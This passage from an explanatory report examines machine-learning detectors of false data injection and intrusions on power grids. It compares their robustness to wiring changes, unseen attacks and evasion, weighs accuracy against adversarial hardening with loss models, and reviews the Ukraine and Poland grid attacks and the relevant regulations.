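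The residual energy J, which the residual test already calculates, can expose this. J is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of its meter. In normal operation it averages ν = m − n, the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Switching a line changes H but not ν, provided the numbers of readings and unknowns stay the same. On the 14-bus grid, J was typically about 41 in normal operation and about 8 under attack, in all four wiring arrangements.

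Liu, Wu and Liu proved a lower limit on this gap that does not depend on the wiring:

average J in normal operation − average J under attack ≥ (1 − c)ν − b

Here c limits how much the errors in the false readings vary relative to ordinary meter noise, and b limits the systematic part of those errors. If c were 0.2 and b were zero, J would average no more than 8.2 under attack on the 14-bus grid. The proof requires false readings that are less noisy than real ones. The researchers did not estimate c or b in their experiments.

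They then trained detectors on one arrangement of the 14-bus grid and tested them on others without retraining. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Wiring used in training | Other wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on J | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Upper and lower limits on J, set from normal data | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Ordinary residual test, upper limit only | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Neural network trained on all the residuals | 0.980 | 0.002 to 0.441 |
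| Neural network trained on raw readings | 0.750 | 0.000 |

On the original wiring, the network trained on all the residuals scored slightly higher than the simple limits on J. An operator who compared the two only on that wiring might have chosen the network and lost most of its protection at the next line change.

The network trained on raw readings levelled off at an F1 near 0.5, even with training examples from ten arrangements, whereas flagging everything would score 0.67 on evenly split data. The network trained on J also did well on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids, where its average F1 after a wiring change was at least 0.986. The researchers trained it separately for each grid.

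This method needs an estimator that uses the current wiring, so an incorrect report of a breaker's position could disrupt it. Several unusual distributions of meter errors did little harm as long as the errors were independent. But when errors at different meters were correlated, the F1 of limits set from normal data fell from about 0.96 to 0.64, even on the original wiring. Errors on a real grid could be correlated if, for example, several meters share a clock.

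Another approach gives the detector the grid's wiring as an input. A graph neural network, for example, treats buses as points and lines as links between them. *Universal Graph Learning for Power System Reconfigurations* (2025) aims to cover the 39-bus and 57-bus systems, along with rewired versions of both, with a single network. The network uses the same extracted features to forecast voltages and to detect false data. The simulated attacks vary in strength, and weaker attacks do less harm but are harder to detect. A detection rate for this method therefore means little unless the attack strength is known.

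A graph network is unlikely to help without the grid's real layout. Hoque and colleagues tried one on their paired recordings, which don't include the layout, by linking time windows with similar data. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.83 on shuffled data and 0.70 on later data, compared with 0.96 and 0.80 for the random forest.

Changes in the grid can also hinder the attacker. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that barely alter the readings but cause a large error in the estimated state. They report that these attacks evaded detectors including LSTMs and autoencoders. They warn that AI tools may change how grids run, making it easier for small attacks to pass as ordinary fluctuations. But the attacker has to learn the grid's behaviour from past readings, and Li, Xiao and colleagues expect the attack to weaken if those readings are scarce,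 inaccurate or out of date.

### Another kind of anomaly

Training on more varied data may help a detector recognise unfamiliar anomalies, but not those that leave no trace in the data it examines. The table shows the recall of Hoque and colleagues' header-based detector by type of attack on real control traffic, at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

| Attack | Recall |
|---|---|
| Blocking reports from a substation | 98% |
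| Replaying old messages | 87% |
| Intercepting and altering messages | 35% |
| Impersonating a legitimate device | 32% |
| Changing reported values | 11% |

Hoque and colleagues also looked for unusual types and sequences of commands. None of the attacks introduced a new type of command, and only interception made the commands noticeably more unusual. The researchers expect the same limit with other protocols because headers do not contain the reported values, but they have not tested this.

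On the simulated 14-bus grid, researchers trained a detector on three kinds of attack and varied which data it could read. The physical data in this test were the residuals.

| Data | Disrupted network traffic | Crudely altered readings | Stealthy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network data | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical data | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The detector's recall was 6%, about the same as its false-alarm rate, so it flagged attacks no more often than normal data. Its training data included stealthy injections, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the failure. The state check, which uses more than the residuals, can still detect some of these attacks.

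Detectors can also miss attacks that are visible in their data if they weren't trained on similar ones. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested this on recordings from a gas-pipeline testbed, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three published detectors, leaving out one category at a time, and measured recall for the missing category. A random forest's recall for commands that tamper with control parameters fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. An LSTM's recall for commands that change the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so an operator would not have noticed the problem from precision alone.

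Some unfamiliar attacks were still easy to detect. The forest and the LSTM caught almost all attacks in one omitted category, which used malicious function codes. The detectors also tended to recognise an omitted attack that sent absurd pressure values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, but recall dropped sharply for an omitted attack that kept its values mostly within the normal range. A capable attacker would be more likely to send plausible values.

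Kus and colleagues suggest that detectors that closely fit known attacks, such as the forest, are less likely to recognise other kinds. Their results only partly support this. The third detector, a support vector machine, had higher recall than the forest for three of the omitted categories and lower recall for the other four. Choosing a detector that is less accurate on known attacks would therefore not reliably protect an operator against new ones.

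Experiments on simulated power grids show a similar failure. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, trained detectors on classical false data injection, which uses the grid's equations, and tested them on three kinds of attack generated by neural networks. The table gives the range of F1 scores on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids.

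| Detector | Classical injection | Generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

Liu, Wu and Liu similarly compared five detectors in their topology study. Four scored at least 0.989 on classical injection and zero on a generated attack. Logistic regression scored only 0.563 on classical injection but was the only one to catch any generated attacks. It caught just 7% of them, with a precision of 14%, which is little evidence that weaker detectors cope better with new attacks. If the test data were evenly split, logistic regression flagged normal readings about six times as often as attacked ones.

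Liu, Wu and Liu tested three detectors that were trained only on normal residuals and so needed no examples of attacks. None caught more than 6% of the generated attacks, barely above the 5% or so of normal data that the thresholds were set to flag. These detectors flag residuals far from the usual values, but the generated attacks produce unusually small residuals. A test for unusually low residual energy catches most of the same attacks, so the residuals did contain the information needed to detect them.

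A detector's confidence may help show when its classifications are unreliable. The header-based detector of Hoque and colleagues had confidence below 0.7 in 91% to 96% of the cases where it missed an attack that manipulated values. A person could review low-confidence windows, but there might be too many. On the paired recordings, setting aside the least confident 20% of windows removed 88% of the errors. With half-second windows, a person would have to review one every 2.5 seconds.

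### Another kind of attacker

Hardening against one attack can protect against others, but the protection may be much weaker. For example, Hoque and colleagues' hardened forest recovered about 80% of the macro-F1 that the ordinary forest lost to random search, but only a third of what that forest lost to the joint attack.

A detector's robustness also depends on the attacks used to train it. On the 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues found that training on feasible attacks protected the detector against such attacks much better than ordinary adversarial training did. Feasible attacks can make large, coordinated changes, so training on small changes to separate inputs may prepare a detector poorly for them.

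Cali and colleagues cite 2016 work in which adversarial training did not help against attacks that take many steps. Such attacks were also less likely to work on other networks, so they would be less useful to an attacker without access to the detector. For the transformer autoencoders, though, training with PGD, which takes many steps, gave less broad protection than training with JSMA.

Limits on residual energy carried over well between the three generated attacks, catching 89% to 99% of them, because all three smooth out meter noise. These limits cannot detect classical stealthy injection, which leaves the residual unchanged, including its noise, so an operator would need another test for that attack, such as the state check.

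Liu, Wu and Liu also tested attacks from generators at earlier stages of training, when the false readings were less smooth. Detection fell to 61% at its lowest, but it was back above 70% by the time these attacks could reliably pass the ordinary residual test. They did not test an attacker who knows about the lower limit on residual energy. Such an attacker might evade detection more often by adapting to both that limit and the ordinary test.

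Knowing more about the grid can make an attacker easier to detect. Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the grid's layout the attacker knew. An attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to detect, because the false readings were large but inconsistent. Only full knowledge made the attack undetectable by the residual test in the linear model. Averaging the results for an attacker with no knowledge and one with full knowledge therefore does not predict how easily an attacker with partial knowledge will be detected.

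### What a study has to report

Cali and colleagues conclude that the trustworthiness of their models varies with the attack method and its budget, and that its trade-off with accuracy should be examined for the specific infrastructure. Both points are reasons not to assume their figures apply to another grid. They planned to test their models under different operating conditions, but their attack results compare only models, defences, attack methods and budgets. An operator cannot tell from these results whether the C-LSTM would still rank first after a line outage or on a grid with different loads.

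Before an operator can rely on a study's figures, it needs to report:

- where the grid model, loads and meter errors came from, and whether the researchers trained a new detector for each grid
- clean and attacked accuracy before and after changes in wiring and load, without retraining
- what data the detector reads, and its recall for each kind of anomaly, including kinds left out of training
- what each attacker knew and could change, and whether the attacker adapted to the hardened detector

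Published code also matters. Kus and colleagues contacted the researchers behind four recent papers because they wanted to test more detectors, but received only one reply, which was negative. They then tried to rebuild the detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results. An operator working from the same papers would probably have done no better.

Operators can measure the false-alarm rate themselves because they have plenty of normal data. With half-minute windows, it would take about 104 days without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, assuming the windows are independent. Recall and accuracy under attack are harder to measure locally because they require examples of attacks. Operators therefore depend on published studies most for these two figures, which are also the least likely to carry over.

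## How to weigh accuracy against adversarial safety for critical infrastructure

Suppose an operator has two versions of a detector, one that catches more of the faults and crude attacks that occur in ordinary operation and one that catches more of the attacks designed to evade detection. The operator needs more than their accuracy figures to choose between them, because missed faults and missed attacks can differ greatly in frequency and harm.

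### Expected loss

A standard way to combine frequency and harm is to calculate the expected loss per year:

L = N₁(1 − r₁)D₁ + N₂(1 − r₂)D₂ + Fc

N₁ is the number of ordinary anomalies in a year, r₁ is the detector's recall for them, and D₁ is the damage from each one it misses. N₂, r₂ and D₂ are the same quantities for evasive attacks. F is the number of false alarms, and c is the cost of dealing with each one. D₁ and D₂ should include only damage that an alarm would have given operators time to prevent.

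The following example is illustrative. Hardening lowers ordinary recall from 0.95 to 0.90, which is an assumption, and raises recall under evasion from 0.26 to 0.53, as in the 14-bus experiment by Hoque and colleagues. The number of false alarms stays the same. Hardening then adds 0.05 × N₁D₁ to the yearly loss and removes 0.27 × N₂D₂, so it pays if

N₂D₂ / N₁D₁ > 0.05 / 0.27 ≈ 0.19

The average yearly damage from evasive attacks, if none were detected, must exceed about 19% of the same figure for ordinary anomalies.

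Suppose the grid has 20 ordinary anomalies a year and each would cost $50,000 if missed, or $1 million in total. Hardening pays if evasive attacks would cost more than about $185,000 a year on average. Attacks that each do $10 million of damage would exceed that average if they happened more than about once every 54 years. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the threshold is about once every 540 years.

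The 19% break-even point is sensitive to the recall figures. The attacker in the 14-bus experiment may not have created new attacks against the hardened detector. If such attacks could push its recall down to 0.36, the gain from hardening would be only 0.10 and the break-even point would rise to 50%. But if hardening lowered ordinary recall by one point instead of five, the break-even point would be below 4%.

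### Adding false alarms

Hardening can also change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector scores a window every 30 seconds and each false alarm costs $20 in staff time. The table shows how the break-even point changes in the same example.

| Rise in false-alarm rate | Extra false alarms per day | Extra cost per year | Break-even point | Break-even frequency of a $10 million attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
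| None | 0 | $0 | 19% | Once in 54 years |
| 0.1 points | 3 | $21,000 | 26% | Once in 38 years |
| 1 point | 29 | $210,000 | 96% | Once in 10 years |
| 5 points | 144 | $1.05 million | 408% | Once in 2.5 years |

Because nearly all windows are normal, hardening that raises the false-positive rate by even one percentage point adds many false alarms. At that rate, hardening is worthwhile only if evasive attacks threaten about as much damage as all ordinary anomalies together.

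Even this table may overstate the benefit of hardening, since it treats each false alarm as a fixed expense. Staff who receive more false alarms may also ignore more real ones. If staff acted on 90% of real alarms before hardening and 80% afterwards, the break-even point would rise from 19% to 71%, even if the alarms themselves cost nothing. An operator should therefore first set both detectors to a false-alarm rate that the control room can tolerate, and then compare their recall.

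### When nobody knows how often attacks will come

Engineers can estimate the frequency of faults from maintenance records, but there are no comparable records for evasive attacks. If an operator has seen no such attack in ten years, the true rate could still be as high as one every three or four years, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 54 years would take about 162 years without an attack. Operators could pool their records to reach that total, but only if they faced similar risks and would have noticed every attack.

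The frequency of evasive attacks also depends on the defence. Attackers have no reason to evade a detector that nobody uses or to disguise an attack that would go unnoticed, but a detector with high recall on ordinary attacks gives them one. Hardening the detector may discourage some attackers, but others may turn to parts of the grid that it does not cover. Cheaper tools could also increase the number of attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), investigators suspect that a large language model wrote the core of a file-destroying program used against a Polish manufacturer in December 2025.

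One response is to ignore how often attacks happen and prepare for the worst case. In the example, an operator would assume that a $10 million attack happens this year. Losses would then average $7.45 million with the ordinary detector and $4.8 million with the hardened one, so the operator would choose hardening. But this rule would justify spending up to $2.65 million a year on extra false alarms, even if the attack came only once a century and hardening prevented only about $27,000 of attack damage a year.

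Operators would do better to calculate the attack frequency at which the decision changes, then ask whether the true frequency is clearly above or below it. If an operator is confident that a $10 million evasive attack will happen at least once in 20 years, hardening that adds no false alarms is worth its cost. If estimates range from once in 10 years to once in 200, the calculation can't show whether hardening is worthwhile, and it may be better to spend money on a cheaper way to limit the damage than on refining the estimate.

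### Attackers who choose their moment

Game theory deals with another weakness of the simple model, which is that attackers can respond to the operator's choices. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, let the operator choose an alarm threshold first. The attacker knows this threshold, starts at the most damaging time and continues until the detector raises an alarm. The operator's loss is

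L = C × FP(η) × T + the sum of D(k) from k = s to k = s + δ(η)

Here η is the threshold, FP(η) is the false-alarm rate per time step, T is the number of steps and C is the cost of investigating a false alarm. D(k) is the damage an undetected attack causes in step k, s is the step in which the attack starts and δ(η) is the detection delay. A lower threshold shortens the delay but raises the false-alarm rate.

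Ghafouri and colleagues tested the model on a water network over one day, with damage proportional to the demand in each hour. Costs are in arbitrary units. With a false-alarm cost of 8, the best fixed threshold had a detection delay of six hours. The most damaging attack started at hour 9 and caused damage of 99, for a total loss of 181.86. The remaining 83 units came from false alarms, which implies a false alarm in about 43% of hours. No control room would accept that rate, so this threshold is an illustration of the method and not a recommended setting.

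They then let the threshold change during the day, at a cost of 10 per change. The best schedule was very insensitive until hour 11, very sensitive from hour 12 to hour 15, when demand was high, and fairly sensitive afterwards. The reported loss fell by 24%, to 138.88, and the damage fell from 99 to 39. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because an attack that began early would continue until hour 12, and the results for the fixed threshold suggest that it would do more than 39 units of damage unless the network used almost no water at night. Changing the threshold was not worthwhile when each change cost 45 or more.

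The idea applies to power grids, where Ghafouri and colleagues also expect disruptions to do more harm when demand is high. An operator could make a detector more sensitive during a winter peak, or while an important line is out for repair. This would bring more false alarms when staff are busiest, so C should be higher then too.

Choosing a setting still requires an estimate of how often attacks happen, because the model assumes one every day. If an attack came on one day in a thousand, the fixed threshold's expected attack damage would fall from 99 to about 0.1 a day, but its false alarms would still add 83. The least sensitive setting, at which false alarms add about 4 a day, would then have a far lower total loss.

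The attacker in this game chooses when to attack but does not alter data to lengthen the delay. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey, points out that when the threshold is low, attackers must also weaken their attacks to stay hidden. Urbina and colleagues' curve of damage against false alarms reflects this benefit, but recall does not.

### The case for putting accuracy first

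The main argument for accuracy is that equipment faults happen all the time, while there seems to be no public account of an attacker evading a learned detector in service on a power grid. On this view, an operator who gives up recall on ordinary faults will certainly miss more of them in order to prevent a hypothetical harm. The best-documented attacks on power systems mostly support the factual part of this argument.

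On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, found that the attackers operated the companies' control systems directly to cause the outage. Malicious software helped them prepare and delayed the repairs, but it did not cause the outage. The attackers may have been inside the networks for six months or more. According to media reports, the companies could not continually monitor their control networks for abnormal activity, so the attackers apparently had no such detector to evade.

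The attack of 17 December 2016 centred on one Ukrainian transmission substation. Operators restored power in about 75 minutes by switching to manual control, according to Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage*. Security companies linked the outage to a program that could send commands to circuit breakers. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the technical analysis of the program as confirmed, but the program's use in the attack only as "possibly true", because the grid company had not said it found the program on its systems. Whichever tool the attackers used, they caused the outage by opening breakers, not by disguising readings.

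On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged communication equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, says the farms lost contact with the distribution companies but kept generating electricity. Operators would not have needed a machine-learning detector to notice that the readings had stopped.

The same attackers tried to destroy data at a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the destructive program. Before that, the attackers had explored the network with tools built into Windows, which helped them avoid detection, and had worked mostly during business hours in the first phase of the intrusion. They hid among the normal activity of the plant's staff and did not need to calculate small changes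 to fool a model. Hiding this way makes an attack harder for any detector to catch without raising false alarms.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack that month on a second, smaller heat and power plant. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators responded quickly enough to keep heat flowing to the 50,000 residents the plant serves, but investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers got in.

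These cases favour a detector that finds intruders early and raises few false alarms. In the Ukrainian attack of 2015 and at the larger Polish plant, operators had months to notice the intrusion. A detector that is better at catching ordinary intrusions would have been more useful than one that resists subtle changes to meter readings.

But the record is weaker evidence about the future. Few operators use learned detectors on live grid data, so attackers have had few opportunities to evade them. A successful evasion might also be mistaken for a faulty meter or an operator's error. The lack of documented cases is a good reason not to assume evasion is common, but it does not justify setting N₂ to zero.

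### The case for putting safety first

The case for adversarial safety depends more on how much damage attacks can do than on how often they happen. A fault occurs at a random time and usually affects one piece of equipment, which operators plan for. An attacker can choose a bad moment and strike several places at once. The attacks on the three Ukrainian companies in 2015 began within half an hour of one another, and the Polish attacks coincided with low temperatures and snowstorms.

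Timing alone can make an attack much more harmful than a fault. Suppose a missed anomaly costs $10,000 in 99% of hours, but $1 million in the other 1%, when the grid is close to its limits. A missed fault at a random time costs $19,900 on average, while a missed attack timed for one of the critical hours costs $1 million, about 50 times as much. With the recall figures from the earlier example and no extra false alarms, hardening would pay if there were one evasive attack for every 270 or so ordinary anomalies. For a grid with 20 ordinary anomalies a year, that is one attack in about 14 years.

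The damage can also spread, because when one line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers who controlled the power consumption of more than 2.5 million devices could make the European grid lose synchronisation, meaning that separate parts of it would no longer run in step. An average based on past incidents leaves out events of this size because none has happened.

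Recorded attacks did far less harm. E-ISAC rated the 2015 outage as low in its effect on the Ukrainian power system as a whole, although the affected companies probably considered it more serious. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid in that day's conditions. However, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a later reassessment of the 2016 attack by the industrial security company Dragos, argues that the attackers attempted something more ambitious than the outage they achieved. If so, the attack's small effect reflects a partial failure, and its 75-minute outage is a poor estimate of how long the next one would last.

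The quick recovery also depended on manual control. In the Dark Reading article, a security specialist warned that repairs could take up to two days in the United States, where substations are more automated. Keeping equipment that staff can operate by hand lowers D₂ for every attack, including those that no detector catches. It also reduces the harm from missed faults, so it does not require a choice between accuracy and safety.

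How an operator should weigh accuracy against adversarial safety depends on what the detector protects. A detector that looks for worn transformers has no adversary, so ordinary recall should come first. The argument for adversarial safety is strongest when false readings could push a heavily loaded grid towards a cascading failure and an attacker could plausibly reach the relevant meters.

### Running two detectors

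An operator can keep the ordinary detector and run the hardened one alongside it, with either able to raise an alarm. Recall for ordinary anomalies is then at least 0.95, the ordinary detector's own recall. An attack has to evade both detectors at once, so recall under evasion is at least as high as the hardened detector's recall against attacks designed to evade it.

Running both detectors produces more false alarms than running one. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair has a rate of between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same windows. With the costs assumed earlier, losing five points of ordinary recall costs $50,000 a year, the same as 2,500 false alarms. Running the pair is therefore better than using the hardened detector alone if it adds fewer than about seven false alarms a day.

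Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would need to fool only one of them, so recall under evasion could be no higher than the ordinary detector's 0.26. Alternatively, the hardened detector's alarms could go straight to the operator, and the ordinary detector's extra alarms could go to a daily review. This arrangement suits slow equipment faults better than fast disturbances.

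### Combining checks that use different data

Two detectors trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Checks that use different information, such as network monitoring, the residual test and the check on the estimated state, are more likely to catch what the others miss.

Existing checks can also make an attacker's task harder. Hoque and colleagues designed attacks with the linear grid model and tested them against an estimator that used the full nonlinear equations. The estimator's residual test stopped flagging the attacks only when the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout.

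Adding checks does not always raise recall if the total number of false alarms must stay the same. Hoque and colleagues combined their forecasting test with the state check by using whichever gave the stronger signal, and set all three versions to a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of trials in which each version raised an alarm.

| Attack | Forecasting test | State check | Combined |
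|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, sudden shift of 0.25° | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 14-bus grid, sudden shift of 0.10° | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| 118-bus grid, growth of 0.02° per step | 14% | 48% | 40% |

The combination did slightly worse than the state check alone in two of the three results. With 50 trials per point on the 118-bus grid, a gap of eight percentage points could be chance, and the state check also had a lower false-alarm rate there. Still, a weak test uses up part of the false-alarm budget, so engineers should add one only if it catches something the others miss, such as coordinated changes at many buses.

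### Passing doubtful cases to people

A detector can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the window to a person or a slower check. The table shows how Hoque and colleagues' random forest performed on the paired recordings at several levels of abstention. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Windows set aside | Accuracy on the rest | Share of all errors set aside |
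|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 69% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 88% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 95% |

Setting aside the first 10% of windows for review removes more than two-thirds of the errors, and each further 10% removes far fewer. Even at one window every half-minute, 10% would mean 288 reviews a day, which would take several people or an automatic check that uses other data.

These results come from shuffled data without an attacker. Abstention relies on the detector having low confidence when it is wrong, but a capable attacker can search for false states that the detector labels normal with high confidence, as in the 14-bus experiment. An attacker could also produce many low-confidence windows to keep the reviewers busy.

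*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* warns that attackers can exploit predictable investigations. If staff investigate only alarms about the most valuable equipment, an attacker can target moderately valuable equipment without prompting an investigation. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining windows would make this strategy riskier and help the operator estimate how many anomalies the detector misses.

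### Limiting automatic action

Limiting what a detector can do on its own reduces the harm from its mistakes. This limit matters most where an attacker could trigger a false alarm that disconnects a healthy line.

*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a correct alarm can lead to the wrong response. The researchers simulated attacks that link separate parts of the 14-bus grid so that disturbances feed back and grow. Load shedding, a common emergency measure, cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Disconnecting the customers at one bus stopped one attack but made another worse, so a rule that always disconnected them would have helped the second attacker.

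One study trained a neural network to predict whether disconnecting a given load would stabilise the grid. It treated calling a harmful action safe as much more dangerous than rejecting a safe one, and set the decision threshold accordingly. Of the actions the network called safe, 95% were, but it recognised only 68% of the safe actions available. Giving up recall makes sense here because an operator usually needs only one safe action. The remaining 5% is a good reason to have a person or an independent calculation check the recommendation if there is time. The study assumes that attackers have left most of the grid's ability to disconnect loads intact.

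An operator could let an anomaly detector act automatically only if the action is small, easy to reverse and supported by a measurement that the attacker is unlikely to control. Protection relays cannot wait for a person, so these limits should apply to what a learned model may add to or block in the existing protection. The conventional relay should keep working if the model fails.

### What laws, standards and guidance require

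Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. They must also tell users the levels of these three qualities against which they tested a system. The Act does not rank accuracy against adversarial safety, and it sets no minimum recall, either under attack or in normal operation.

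Whether these duties apply to a grid detector depends on its purpose. Annex III classes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply as high-risk. Recital 55 explains that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A model that helps a relay protect equipment from faults would probably be covered, but one that only searches network traffic for intruders probably would not. Article 15 may therefore not require adversarial robustness in the detectors most likely to be attacked. A model that looks for both faults and attacks could be covered, because it is not used solely for cybersecurity.

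These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

The North American reliability standard CIP-015 addresses the gap that E-ISAC noted in Ukraine by requiring owners of the more important grid control systems to monitor traffic inside their protected networks and to detect and evaluate anomalous activity. It does not require machine learning or set a target for recall, false alarms or resistance to evasion, so a utility could comply with a detector that an informed attacker can easily fool. The standard concerns network activity, so it would not by itself lead a utility to check for stealthy changes in meter readings.

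In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. The guidance's central advice to operators is to keep people involved in important decisions and to plan how the AI system can fail safely. This supports limiting automatic action, whichever detector an operator chooses.

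*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks and defences, discusses the conflict most directly. It warns that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to resist attacks less well, and that systems optimised for resistance may be less accurate. The comparisons of grid detectors do not show this pattern consistently, but the institute's advice does not depend on it. The institute concludes that organisations will usually have to accept some trade-off and set priorities according to the system and its use.
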